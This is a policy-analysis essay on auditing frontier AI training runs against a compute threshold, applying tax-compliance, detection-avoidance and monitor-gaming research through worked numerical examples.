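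For training runs, a rebate could cover the cost of hosting an audit. If an honest developer spends 2 million on staff time for the inspectors, the regulator can repay this after a clean audit without rewarding anyone who lied. A lower fee for every "below" report would reward both honest developers and those who lied.

Kim Border did not expect rebates to become law. In *The Tax Compliance*, a March 1986 Caltech magazine article, Border doubted that a government could fairly "throw the dice" and pay some honest people but not others. A rebate paid from the regulator's own budget would also discourage an uncommitted regulator from auditing, as bonuses for compliance do.

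### After the reports arrive

Auditing just over 25% of "below" reports keeps every developer honest only if the regulator sticks to that rate. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) call such a promise from the IRS, the American tax authority, an "empty threat" because the IRS would do better to depart from it once tax returns have been filed.

They therefore studied an IRS that makes no promises and decides whether to audit only after reading the returns. The version with two income levels, in Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, fits the threshold example almost exactly. As in the inspection game, auditing pays only at a violation rate of at least 10%, which here means that 10% of "below" reports must be false. Let q be the share of runs that are truly above the threshold and a the share of those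 that developers misreport. The share of "below" reports that are false is then

aq/(1 − q + aq).

Setting this equal to 10% gives a = (1 − q)/(9q). The general formula is a = (1 − q)c/(q(h − d − c)). If half of all runs are truly above (q = 1/2), developers misreport 11% of those runs.

| Runs truly above | Of those, misreported | "Below" reports audited | Regulator's loss per run | Loss with commitment |
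|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 25% | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 44% | 25% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Developers misreport a larger share of large runs when such runs are rarer. An audit prevents as much harm as it costs only if a tenth of the reports of runs below the threshold are false, and there are more honest reports of this kind when large runs are rare. If only 5% of runs are above the threshold, false reports cannot reach a tenth. Even if developers misreport all of these runs, an audit prevents 4 million of harm on average and costs 8 million. The regulator therefore never audits, and developers misreport every large run.

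This is a problem because a threshold meant for the most capable models will probably have few runs above it. A regulator that can commit to its audit rate would still find audits worthwhile here, and would until the share of large runs fell to about 2%.

The regulator can also rule out runs that could not have reached the threshold. Suppose that five of 100 runs are above it, and that the developers of 75 others clearly own too few chips to have reached it. One in five of the remaining 25 runs is then above the threshold. This makes audits worthwhile, and developers misreport about two large runs instead of five.

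*Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) reaches a related conclusion in a richer model without commitment, where taxpayers can have any income and the IRS chooses how much effort to put into verifying each return. Within a group of similar taxpayers, the IRS puts less effort into verifying higher reports, and people with higher true incomes under-report by less. But groups with better opportunities for high income under-report more than other groups, and the IRS investigates them more. A regulator that followed this pattern would be most suspicious of a small declared run from a company with a very large data centre.

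Appeals to conscience have little effect on misreporting in these models. Suppose half of all developers always tell the truth. False reports must still reach 10% of all reports claiming a run is below the threshold before audits are worthwhile, so the other half misreport 22% of their large runs instead of 11%, and the total stays the same. Louis Wilde, quoted by Caltech, concluded that television advertisements urging people to be good citizens "may not be to the point at all". In the threshold example, such appeals would reduce misreporting only once developers willing to lie accounted for fewer than 11% of large runs. The regulator would then stop auditing, and those developers would lie about every large run.

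### Choosing among several lies

If a rule has more than two categories, a developer can choose which lie to tell. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how to set audit rates in that case, for an authority that can commit to them. They have in mind such things as welfare benefits and loans. Someone who reports type k receives pay(k), the authority audits a share p(k) of those reports, and a liar who is caught pays pen(k). The lie is therefore worth

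pay(k) − p(k)·pen(k).

If the authority wants this lie to be worth exactly u, it should audit a share

p(k) = (pay(k) − u)/pen(k).

In an example with three classes of training run, a developer earns 100 after compliance costs if it declares its run "large", 150 for "medium" and 200 for "small". The penalty for any lie is 400, so passing off a large run as small gains 100 if undetected or loses a net 300 if caught, as before. To keep developers with large runs honest, the expected payoff from each lie has to be slightly less than the 100 they earn by telling the truth. The regulator should therefore audit just over 25% of "small" reports, just over 12.5% of "medium" reports and none of the "large" ones.

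Auditing both smaller classes at 20% would fail because reporting a large run as small would still gain a developer 200 − 80 = 120, so every developer with a large run would do it. Meanwhile, "medium" reports would get more audits than they needed. A developer tells only its most profitable lie, so spending more to make its other lies even less profitable wastes money.

The audit rate has to be just over the threshold because Das and colleagues judge each policy by its worst equilibrium, the outcome that is worst for the authority among all those in which everyone acts in their own interest. In their two-type example, lying and honesty are worth the same at an audit rate of exactly one quarter, so everyone might lie, and the authority's payoff is 0.25. Slightly above one quarter, everyone is honest and its payoff is almost 1.875. No policy is the best one, because the authority can always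 gain a little by moving closer to one quarter from above. Their algorithm gets as close to the best payoff as one likes.

A regulator that has only estimated what developers stand to gain from lying should audit "below" reports at a rate well above the estimated minimum needed to deter it. In the original threshold example, with half of all runs truly above the threshold, auditing one percentage point too many of these reports costs about $40,000 per run. Auditing one point too few leads every developer with a large run to lie, and the regulator's loss rises from $1 million to about $42 million per run. The increase would be smaller if developers differed in what they gained, but auditing too little would probably still cost far more than auditing too much.

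The best policy may also tolerate some false reports. The regulator could audit just over 12.5% of "small" reports and no "medium" ones. Developers with medium runs would then report honestly, while those with large runs would all declare them "medium". The algorithm picks such a policy whenever the authority loses less from the lies than it would spend on the audits needed to stop them. A bank might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but a safety regulator would first need a credible estimate of the harm from the false reports.

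A regulator could instead look at the whole pattern of reports and audit more when suspiciously many runs are reported as "small". Das and colleagues prove that this does no better than fixed audit rates if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than the payoffs from the reports, and if no single report noticeably changes the pattern. People respond only to the audit rates they end up facing, so any behaviour an adaptive rule produces could also be produced by some set of fixed rates.

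The second assumption is reasonable for millions of benefit claimants but not for frontier developers, because one false report among 20 runs visibly changes the pattern of reports. If the regulator knew from other evidence that three large runs had taken place and received only two "large" reports, it would know that somebody had lied. So the theorem is a poor reason for a regulator of frontier AI to ignore the pattern.

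Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how few checks are enough when penalties are limited and an honest person must never get less than they deserve. They imagine a home exam in which students report their own marks, between 0 and 1, and the teacher can retest some of them in class. Everyone gets at least a floor mark γ without any check. The teacher retests a student who reports a higher mark t with probability

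(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

where −ξ is the lowest mark the teacher may give a cheat. This is the formula of Das and colleagues again, with the value of every such lie held at γ, which the student could have had anyway. With a floor of 0.5 and no negative marks, the teacher retests half of the students who report a perfect score and 37.5% of those who report 0.8. Without the floor, the teacher would have to retest everyone who reported a mark above zero.

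Meir and colleagues prove that for any other scheme meeting their conditions, some choice of floor makes theirs at least as good on both accuracy and the number of checks. Their scheme also keeps students honest even if the teacher knows nothing about how many of them are weak.

The saving comes from overrating the weakest students, and a safety regulator may be wrong to accept that kind of error. Suppose the mark were a developer's result on a required safety test, and higher marks brought lighter oversight. The regulator would treat every developer that scored below 0.5, even one that scored zero, as if it had scored 0.5. The floor is acceptable only if the oversight at 0.5 is strict enough for the worst developer.

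### Too few auditors

So far the regulator could make as many audits as it was willing to pay for. Suppose instead that it has the staff for 20 audits a year, and that 50 of 100 runs are above the threshold. If every developer is honest, 50 runs are reported as "below" and each has a 40% chance of an audit, which is high enough that developers do better by being honest. If every developer with a large run lies, all 100 are reported as "below" and the chance drops to 20%, which is low enough that those developers do better by lying. Each false report lowers the chance that the others are caught, which Graetz and colleagues call a congestion effect.

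They solved the game for a regulator that cannot commit to an audit policy in advance and faces a very large number of taxpayers. With the payoffs used here, the result depends on how many of the 100 runs the regulator can audit.

- Below 12.5 audits, every large run is misreported.
- Between 12.5 and 25, universal lying is still an equilibrium, but there can be others. With 20 audits, there is one in which developers misreport 60% of large runs.
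- Above 25, the limit no longer matters and the misreporting rate is 11%, as before.

They note that, in the middle range, taxpayers are better off if they all lie, and might organise a "tax revolt" to bring this about. A handful of developers would coordinate more easily than millions of taxpayers.

An underfunded regulator cannot ensure truthful reports by committing to an audit policy. Das and colleagues show that if the budget covers no more than a critical share of all runs, which is 25% here, universal lying is an equilibrium under every audit policy, including adaptive ones. The regulator therefore needs the capacity for 26 audits. It will make only 13 once developers believe in that capacity and tell the truth, so a finance ministry could easily mistake the unused half for waste.

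### Lower penalties for owning up

A regulator can also run fewer audits by giving violators a reason to report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which enforcers catch violators with some probability.

In this example, the violation saves 100 and the full penalty is 400, so a violator who is penalized has a net loss of 300. If the chance of an audit is 26%, staying silent costs a violator 104 on average. If the regulator charges 103 to anyone who comes forward, confessing is cheaper than staying silent but still costs more than the 100 the violation saved. Kaplow and Shavell point to two advantages of self-reporting. The regulator doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people pay a known amount instead of risking the full penalty.

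No developer in this example would violate the rule on purpose, so confession is useful mainly for accidents, such as when a run grows past the threshold or a team forgets a safety step. If the developer confesses early enough, the regulator also avoids most of the harm.

The discount for confessing has to be small, because at a charge of 60 the developer could break the rule deliberately, confess and keep 40. The regulator also has to keep auditing developers that stay silent, or no developer has a reason to confess and pay 103.

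### Facts that someone else reports

In the early 1980s the IRS audited about 2% of tax returns. Graetz and colleagues calculated that, even with a fine of three times the evaded tax, the IRS would have needed the capacity to audit more than 25% of returns to get any compliance at all. Yet estimates at the time put unreported income at only 10 to 15% of total income. One likely reason is that employers also reported wages to the IRS, whose computers compared them with what employees had reported.

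The best evidence on this comes from a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 income tax filers, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of income that a third party also reported, and on 37% of income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a 2010 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

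The experiment did not randomise which income had a second reporter, so other differences between types of income, such as wages and business income, may explain part of the gap. But the gap between 0.3% and 37% is probably too large for those differences to explain all of it.

Kleven and colleagues assigned the audits and letters at random. They found that people who had been audited reported substantially more of their own income the next year, which suggests that the audit raised their estimate of the chance of detection. The letters also increased compliance, especially when they stated a higher probability of an audit. The letters raised the chance of an audit without changing the fine, so this is unusually clear evidence that a higher chance of an audit improves compliance, though it comes from individuals and covers one year.

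Third-party reports also make it easier for the regulator to commit to audits, because an audit prompted by two conflicting reports will probably find something, and the regulator will therefore want to carry it out. Caltech describes the matching of wage reports as the closest the IRS comes to binding itself in advance, since everyone knows that a mismatch leads to an audit. In practice, though, the IRS investigated only 38% of the under-reporting cases that matching turned up in 1979 (3.6 million of 9.4 million), according to Graetz and colleagues. With the payoffs used here, even a 38% chance of investigation would deter a false report that was certain to produce a mismatch.

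Some facts about a training run could have a second reporter of this kind.

| Fact about the run | Who else could report it | What that report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available for it | Chip makers and sellers | What the chips were used for |
| Computing time rented for it | Cloud provider | Whether the time went to one run or several |
| Electricity used | Power company | Which computation used it |
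| Safety tests by outsiders | The outside testers | Tests that the developer ran itself |
| Data, code and internal safety steps | Usually nobody | Almost everything |

The second reporter has to be independent of the developer. A cloud company that has invested billions in a developer has more reason to overlook a false declaration than an employer has to understate a clerk's wages. A developer that trains its models on its own chips in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on it, much as a self-employed person has no employer to report their income.

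Like wages, the size of a very large run can therefore be checked against other parties' records, because the run leaves traces with suppliers. Safety steps are harder to check this way. A regulator with few auditors could use matching to catch most false reports that a run was below the threshold, and use its audits mainly to check whether developers took the safety steps they reported.

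## When the developer can alter the evidence

The evidence for those safety steps is usually stored on the developer's own computers, so a developer that has broken a rule could alter it before inspectors arrive. The models so far leave this out. In Young and Belmonte's oracle game, every answer is true ("no fake information"), and a buyer who gets no answer knows it. Solan and Yariv allow false signals, but the errors occur by chance. In the reporting models, a developer can lie to the regulator, but an audit always exposes the lie.

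Concealment here means any effort or spending by a violator that lowers the chance that an inspection finds the truth. It can result in missing evidence, which the regulator notices, or false evidence, which the regulator may not notice.

### Missing records and false ones

In the oracle game, evidence is missing only by chance, so its absence carries no information about what the developer did. If violators can withhold records, a missing record is evidence of a violation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training runs contain a violation, that violators withhold the training log half the time, and that honest developers lose theirs 5% of the time. Then 50 of the 95 missing logs belong to violators, so a missing log raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 53%.

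A false log, by contrast, looks like the record of a compliant run, so a regulator that takes it at face value becomes more confident that the developer is innocent.

An obvious remedy for missing records is to treat them as a sign of guilt, and courts sometimes do. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes a lawsuit that accused the investment bank Morgan Stanley of aiding a fraud at the Sunbeam Corporation. The bank stonewalled over its emails, so the court shifted the burden of proof onto it. When the stonewalling continued, the court ordered the jury to accept that the bank had taken part in the fraud.

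A developer that expects this treatment has less reason to withhold a log and more reason to supply a false one. If the 50 violators who used to withhold their logs now hand over convincing false ones, the 45 logs still missing all belong to honest developers, so the rule punishes only them. The rule also weakens deterrence. The full penalty in the running example is 400 million dollars, so a 5% chance of losing a log costs an honest developer 20 million on average. Complying is then worth −20 million dollars instead of 0, and the deterrence threshold rises from 25% to 30%.

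Sanchirico argues that punishing people for hiding evidence also encourages them to hide it better, because the punishment applies only if somebody discovers the hiding. Presuming guilt is a mild punishment, because it only makes the original penalty more likely. If it raises the chance of a 400 million penalty from 50% to 90%, it adds 160 million to the developer's expected penalty, much less than the 400 million the developer was trying to escape.

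The rule is still worth having because a violator could otherwise withhold records without penalty. But it does nothing about false records, and a regulator that adopts it will probably receive more of them.

### Paying to hide a violation

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added concealment to the economic theory of law enforcement by letting offenders spend resources to lower their chance of being caught and fined. Becker's framework favours very high fines and little policing, but Malik found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders use up resources trying to avoid it.

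The following illustration applies the idea to a training run. The formula and the numbers are invented. The payoffs are as before (g = 100 and f = 300, in millions of dollars). The regulator buys a detection probability of I, and a violator who spends m on concealment reduces it to

D = I·exp(−m/s).

A higher s means concealment is more expensive. At s = 40, a developer that spends 40 million on concealment cuts the chance of detection to 37% of the level the regulator paid for, and spending 80 million cuts it to 14% of that level. The developer knows I, but the regulator cannot see m.

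Violating is worth g − (g + f)·D − m. Another million spent on concealment reduces the expected penalty by (g + f)·D/s million, so the violator keeps spending until this equals 1. At that point

D = s/(g + f),

and I has dropped out. Once the regulator buys more than s/(g + f), the actual chance of detection stays there however much more it buys. The extra intensity only raises the violator's spending, which is m = s·ln(I(g + f)/s). With s = 40, the actual chance of detection sticks at 10%.

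| Detection the regulator buys | Spending on concealment | Actual chance of detection | Value of violating | Value if concealment were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 27.7 | 10% | 32.3 | 20 |
| 30% | 43.9 | 10% | 16.1 | −20 |
| 40% | 55.5 | 10% | 4.5 | −60 |
| 45% | 60.2 | 10% | −0.2 | −80 |

More auditing does deter the developer in the end, but it takes about 45% instead of 25%. In symbols the new threshold is

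(s/(g + f))·exp(g/s − 1).

At the threshold, the cover-up costs the violator 60 million and the remaining 10% risk of detection costs 40 million, which together cancel the gain of 100 million. Most of the deterrence here therefore comes from the cost of concealment. Sanchirico similarly argues that in corporate fraud, a dollar spent avoiding a penalty is much like a dollar of penalty to the violator, so concealment costs count as part of the sanction.

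A regulator would have trouble seeing this in its own statistics. As it raised I from 10% to 40%, it would still catch a tenth of violations, and might conclude that the extra money was wasted even though the violations were about to stop. The returns also diminish, because each doubling of I adds the same 27.7 million to the cost of violating, whether I rises from 10% to 20% or from 20% to 40%.

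If concealment is cheaper, at s = 25, even certain inspection does not deter the violation. The violator spends 69 million on concealment, faces a 6.25% chance of detection and still comes out almost 6 million ahead. The law can deter the violation only by raising the loss f above about 402. A smaller increase, to 350, would leave the violation profitable and reduce the chance of detection to 5.6%, because the violator would spend more on concealment to avoid the larger penalty.

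The detection rate stays constant because each million spent on concealment removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If concealment became less effective as the developer did more of it, additional audits would catch somewhat more violators; if it became more effective, they would catch fewer. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, studies a version of Malik's model in which policing and concealment reinforce each other, and finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests while more crimes may occur. In that version, the highest possible fine is still efficient if concealment responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. In the illustration, concealment responds to both equally, since only the product I(g + f) matters.

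### More audits, more violations

In the cases discussed so far, concealment only makes audits less effective. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that more punishment or enforcement may even increase crime.

This can happen when one cover-up hides several violations. Suppose a developer plans two training runs. Breaking the rules would save it 200 million in the first and 60 million in the second, and each detected violation carries a penalty of 400 million. The developer can make a single payment of 130 million to cut the chance of detection in both runs by 90%.

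| Detection the regulator buys | Best plan without concealment | Best plan with concealment | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Violate in the first run, worth 120 | Violate in both, worth 114 | One violation, not concealed |
| 30% | Violate in the first run, worth 80 | Violate in both, worth 106 | Two violations, both concealed |

Raising the detection probability from 20% to 30% makes it worthwhile for the developer to pay for a cover-up. Once it has done so, a second violation costs little more, so the number of violations doubles. The average number that the regulator catches falls from 0.2 to 0.06, so anyone reading its records would think compliance had greatly improved.

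In the earlier illustration, where each violation needed its own concealment, more auditing could never make violating more attractive. It is an open question which case is closer to frontier AI. But a company's training runs share staff, software and record-keeping, so the company could plausibly spend once on concealment that covers many runs.

### Punishing the cover-up

A penalty for concealment makes violating less attractive and so deters some violations. But Sanchirico points out that, because a violator can always choose to hide nothing, such penalties can never deter more than the original penalty would if nobody concealed. In the illustration with s = 40, penalties for concealment could lower the threshold from 45% towards 25%, but not below it.

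Penalties are worse at deterring concealment than at deterring the violation itself, because a developer that hides a violation can also hide the fact that it did so. In theory the law could impose a heavier penalty for each further layer of concealment, but investigators can hardly tell the layers apart. When Sanchirico examined the American sentencing guidelines, the added penalty instead shrank with each layer. For someone without a criminal record, obstructing an investigation led to roughly 18 months in prison, obstructing the case about that obstruction added about six months, and any further layers added nothing.

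Sanchirico would rather make concealment harder, by exploiting how difficult it is to keep a false story consistent and how easily conspiracies break down. A training run involves many engineers, who would all have to give the same account. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compare punishing concealment with regulating it in advance, and find that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to conceal.

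In the illustration, making concealment harder means raising s.

| s | Detection needed to deter the violation |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | 25% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 40 | 45% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 25 | Impossible |

No amount of inspection is enough when s is below about 27. Above that level, a modest increase in s can replace a great deal of auditing. For example, raising s from 30 to 40 lowers the chance of detection the regulator needs by 32 percentage points.

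Concealment also undermines the discount for confessing described in the previous section. At an audit rate of 26%, staying silent cost a violator 104 million on average, slightly more than the 103 million charge for confessing. If the violator can conceal evidence at s = 40, staying silent costs only 78 million. The charge would have to be below 78 million to make confessing worthwhile, but a developer could then break the rule on purpose, confess and keep at least 22 million.

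Sanchirico notes that companies may even disclose small violations to hide large ones, if admitting one violation slows or stops an investigation. This is one possible reason why the violations that companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under its self-reporting programme were disproportionately minor.

### When the regulator suspects the evidence

A regulator rarely knows whether a particular developer can falsify its records. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023) analyse a game with this uncertainty in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, using bomb builders, market entrants and hackers as examples.

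One player secretly decides whether to do something harmful. The second player receives a signal about that choice, which is correct with probability α, and decides whether to retaliate. The first player may have a technology that makes the signal random, with either reading equally likely. Only the first player knows whether it has the technology, but the second knows the probability β that it does. The second player can't tell a disrupted signal from a normal one, so the model covers false evidence but not missing evidence.

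Only a mover that does harm uses the technology to alter the signal. An innocent mover wants the signal to be accurate, because an accurate signal will probably clear it.

The payoffs from the earlier game, in which the regulator could halt a run on suspicion, show how this works. A halt costs an innocent developer 40, a violator 300 and the regulator 20, and a violation that the regulator does not stop costs it 100. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time and costs nothing. (The published model assumes that the retaliator strictly prefers hitting a guilty target to hitting an innocent one. Here it is indifferent, which does not change the figures.)

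| | Nobody can disrupt | 2% can disrupt | 10% can disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on which the regulator acts | 28% | 28% | 51% |
| Violation rate of developers that can't disrupt | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Violation rate of developers that can disrupt | – | 100% | 48% |
| Overall violation rate | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Compliant runs halted by mistake | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Average payoff of a developer that can't disrupt | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
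| Average payoff of a developer that can disrupt | – | 43.8 | −2.0 |
| Regulator's average loss | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

When few developers can disrupt the signal, those few do very well, because the regulator treats most alarms as false and a disrupting violator sets one off only half the time. When 10% can disrupt it, the regulator acts on about half of all alarms, because a violator that triggers fewer alarms needs a harsher response to each one. Compliant runs still set off false alarms 10% of the time, so the regulator mistakenly halts almost twice as many of them.

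Ma and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the suspicion of disruption grows, the retaliator becomes more aggressive, or at least no less so, and neither type of mover does harm more often. But none of them gains, and the retaliator loses because it mistakenly punishes more innocent movers. At any given level of suspicion, the technology never hurts its owner, so the owner cannot credibly promise not to use it. This is true even when suspicion is high enough that everyone would be better off if nobody had the technology, as in the last column of the table.

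Overall harm may not fall even when each type of developer does less harm. In the table, the overall violation rate rises from 2.7% to 4.8% because more developers belong to the type that violates more. Alarms are also less informative, so violations have to be more common before acting on an alarm is worthwhile for the regulator.

These results depend on both sides knowing how suspicious the retaliator is. When the suspicion is private, a suspicious retaliator can do better than a trusting one. In one example, where the signal is right only 55% of the time, a retaliator that is 90% sure it faces a disrupter has an expected payoff of 0.735, compared with 0.611 for one that is 10% sure, where 1 is the best outcome. A regulator may therefore have reason to keep its doubts about a developer's records private.

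An honest developer should want to show that it can't alter its records. That proof benefits both the developer and the regulator, so the regulator might reasonably share the cost.

### Gaming the monitors

Evidence from industries other than AI development shows that people who know when and how someone will check on them use that knowledge to their advantage.

To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure particulate air pollution only once every six days, and it publishes the dates a year in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the schedule with 13 years of satellite readings, which cover every day. Particulate pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap was more than 7% in counties close to breaching the standard, and almost zero after a period of good air. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap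 disappeared where a site closed.

The monitors accurately measured pollution on the days they ran, but someone had made those days unrepresentative, and local governments seem to have contributed. They face penalties if their county fails the standard, and they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on a monitoring day. Zou compares the pattern to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's diesel cars detected an official emissions test and lowered emissions while the test lasted, so the regulator drew the wrong conclusion from accurate readings.

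The 1.6% gap is small, but polluters in a county can't easily coordinate, and each gains little from a good reading. A single developer that controls its own training run doesn't need to coordinate with others and has more to gain from a good result.

Advance notice also matters when a human does the checking. In May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, moved routine health inspections of kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes to video calls, which inspectors had to schedule in advance. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors can test for equally well by video. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these after the change, relative to kitchens that still received ordinary visits, but the whole decrease disappeared at the next in-person visit. At that visit, they also found 28% more violations of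 all kinds than before the change. The kitchens had apparently become less careful, as deterrence theory predicts when the chance of detection falls.

Missing evidence can follow a pattern too. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether American pollution monitors tended to be off on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Any one gap could have an innocent cause, such as broken equipment, but equipment doesn't break more often because bad air is forecast. An AI regulator could likewise learn more from the timing of missing records across many runs than from any single gap.

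False readings are harder to spot, and the best evidence of them comes from China. In 2016 the central government transferred the operation of air monitors from city governments, which had been manipulating the data, to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the probability of a city giving other business to the firm that ran its monitors then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its monitors reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Cities also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against firms near the monitors. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the cities with these contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of what the reform had achieved.

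Researchers could expose the gaming in China and on unmonitored days because satellites gave them a second measurement the polluters did not control. Most of what happens inside a training run has no such second measurement unless someone builds it in beforehand.

### Simulated companies

Two simulations from 2026 are closer to AI regulation. The companies in them are computer programs that follow assumed rules, so the results show what could happen under those rules, not what real developers do.

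In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports a number between 0 and 1, such as a measure of its system's performance, in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks four of the rounds. In the main test of secrecy, the company wants to overstate the number by 0.05.

| What the company knows | What it does | Simulations in which the auditor catches it | Average rounds before detection |
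|---|---|---|---|
| The exact audit dates | Overstates only in unaudited rounds | 0% | Never detected |
| Nothing about the dates | Overstates in every round | 100% | 1.3 |
| Nothing, but guesses four dates | Reports honestly on those dates only | 100% | 2.1 |

The number of audits is the same in each row. The first result follows from the set-up, since the company is honest whenever it is audited. The other results are also less impressive than they appear, because the simulated company has no payoffs and never decides that misreporting is too risky. A real company that did not know the audit dates might overstate once and stop. With four random audits in 12 rounds, it would escape detection two times in three.

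The benchmark includes a second kind of failure, which secrecy does not prevent. The auditor allows for random error, and must allow for more when a report uses fewer cases. It accepts a discrepancy of about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and about 0.10 with 100. A company that bases its report on 100 cases can therefore overstate by 0.05 in every round without formally failing an audit, even if the auditor checks all 12 rounds. Requiring at least 500 cases exposes this at the first audit, but would also flag a company that honestly had only 100 cases to report. For safety tests on AI models, this suggests that a regulator should set a minimum test size as well as a pass mark.

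*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error where the legal line lies. Each market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods, and the main results average 30 runs of each of five regulatory regimes. Firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They repeat what has been profitable and copy successful competitors. The regimes differ in how precisely they spell out the rule in machine-readable form and in how the regulator responds. The table shows the share of firms whose conduct is legal but very close to the limit, and an index of harm to consumers.

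| Regime | Firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rule, never updated | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, updated when harm rises | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rule, regulator also learns by trial and error | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Precise rule with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The anti-gaming measures make audits partly random and add a check that responds to signs of actual harm, whether or not the firm appears to meet the rule, without changing the expected number of audits. In a separate test, He left out these measures and instead raised the audit probability from 12% to 16%. Harm was 0.196, about the same as with ordinary updates. Removing only the check on harm brought harm back up to 0.197, whereas removing only the random element left it at 0.179. So in this simulation, most of the reduction in harm came from checking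 outcomes, and increasing audits by a third had almost no effect.

The simulation assumes that a precise rule makes it easier for firms to adjust and to copy each other, so it is unsurprising that they end up closer to the limit. The simulation gives better evidence on how the remedies compare, but that comparison assumes the regulator can observe harm with only some noise and delay. For a frontier model, the most important harm might appear only once, and too late for the regulator to respond.

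### What remains of the earlier predictions

The table adds concealment to the oracle game, using s = 40 and the same information price as before (k = 0.0625). It assumes that the regulator can sanction a developer only after finding a violation, and that each violation needs its own cover-up.

| | Answers always true | Violators can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection the regulator must buy to deter | 25% | 45% |
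| Violations it actually catches | 25% | 10% |
| Violation rate, f = 300 | 10% | 80% |
| Violation rate, f = 900 | 4% | 32% |
| Violation rate, information half the price (k = 0.125) | 5% | 40% |
| Regulator's loss per run without commitment (f = 300) | 9 | 77 |
| Regulator's loss per run with commitment (f = 300) | 1 | 3.2 |

The violation rate rises from 10% to 80% because a cover-up removes 78% of the detection that the regulator pays for. Audits then find so little that they are worth their cost only if violations are very common.

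Some predictions still hold when the developer can alter the evidence. Violating is still unprofitable above some chance of detection, as long as concealment is not too cheap. Heavier penalties and cheaper information still lower the violation rate by the same proportions as before. The case for commitment becomes much stronger, because a regulator that can bind itself to buy a 45% chance of detection deters every violation for 3.2 million per run, while one that cannot loses 77 million.

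Audits protect honest developers less when developers can alter the evidence. A clean record is weaker evidence of compliance if it might be false, and a regulator that suspects falsification makes more mistakes that harm honest developers. The detection rate is also a poorer guide to policy, because it can stay the same while deterrence improves.

Two predictions can reverse when the developer can alter the evidence. First, an audit that yields no answer, previously uninformative, becomes a reason for suspicion, at least until violators learn to supply false answers instead. A regulator with the power to halt runs on suspicion could use these unanswered audits to hold the violation rate to 20% or less, but it would struggle to defend an order against a developer whose records looked complete. Second, if one cover-up can protect many violations, raising the chance of detection may lead to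 more violations and fewer findings.

How much of this applies to frontier developers depends mainly on s. If hiding a violation were so expensive that s was 100 or more, no violator would conceal at the original threshold, and every figure in the "always true" column would hold again.

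## What an inspection of a training run can establish

How hard it is to hide a violation depends on what inspectors can check the developer's account against. In the models, the chance of detection is a smooth curve, I(x), that rises with spending. For a real training run, the regulator would pay for particular checks, such as reading logs, repeating calculations or counting the chips in a data centre, and some facts might be impossible to establish however much it spent.

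Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to confirm both that declared runs went as the developer describes and that no large run went undeclared. Good records can confirm the developer's account of a declared run, but they can't rule out an undeclared one, because the developer would leave it out.

| What the regulator wants to know | Main evidence | How an outsider could confirm it |
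|---|---|---|
| Whether a run took place | Chip inventories, job logs, cloud bills | Account for all the hours the chips were available |
| How much compute it used | Chip-hours, size of the model and its training data | Calculate the total in two ways |
| Which data went into it | Datasets, filtering code, training logs | Recompute a sample of the run |
| Which safety steps the developer took | Versions of the code, staff messages, decision logs | Interview staff, compare checkpoints from before and after the step |
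| What the tests found | Test outputs, the saved model | Repeat the test |

Cloud providers hold some of the evidence for the first two rows. The developer usually holds the rest.

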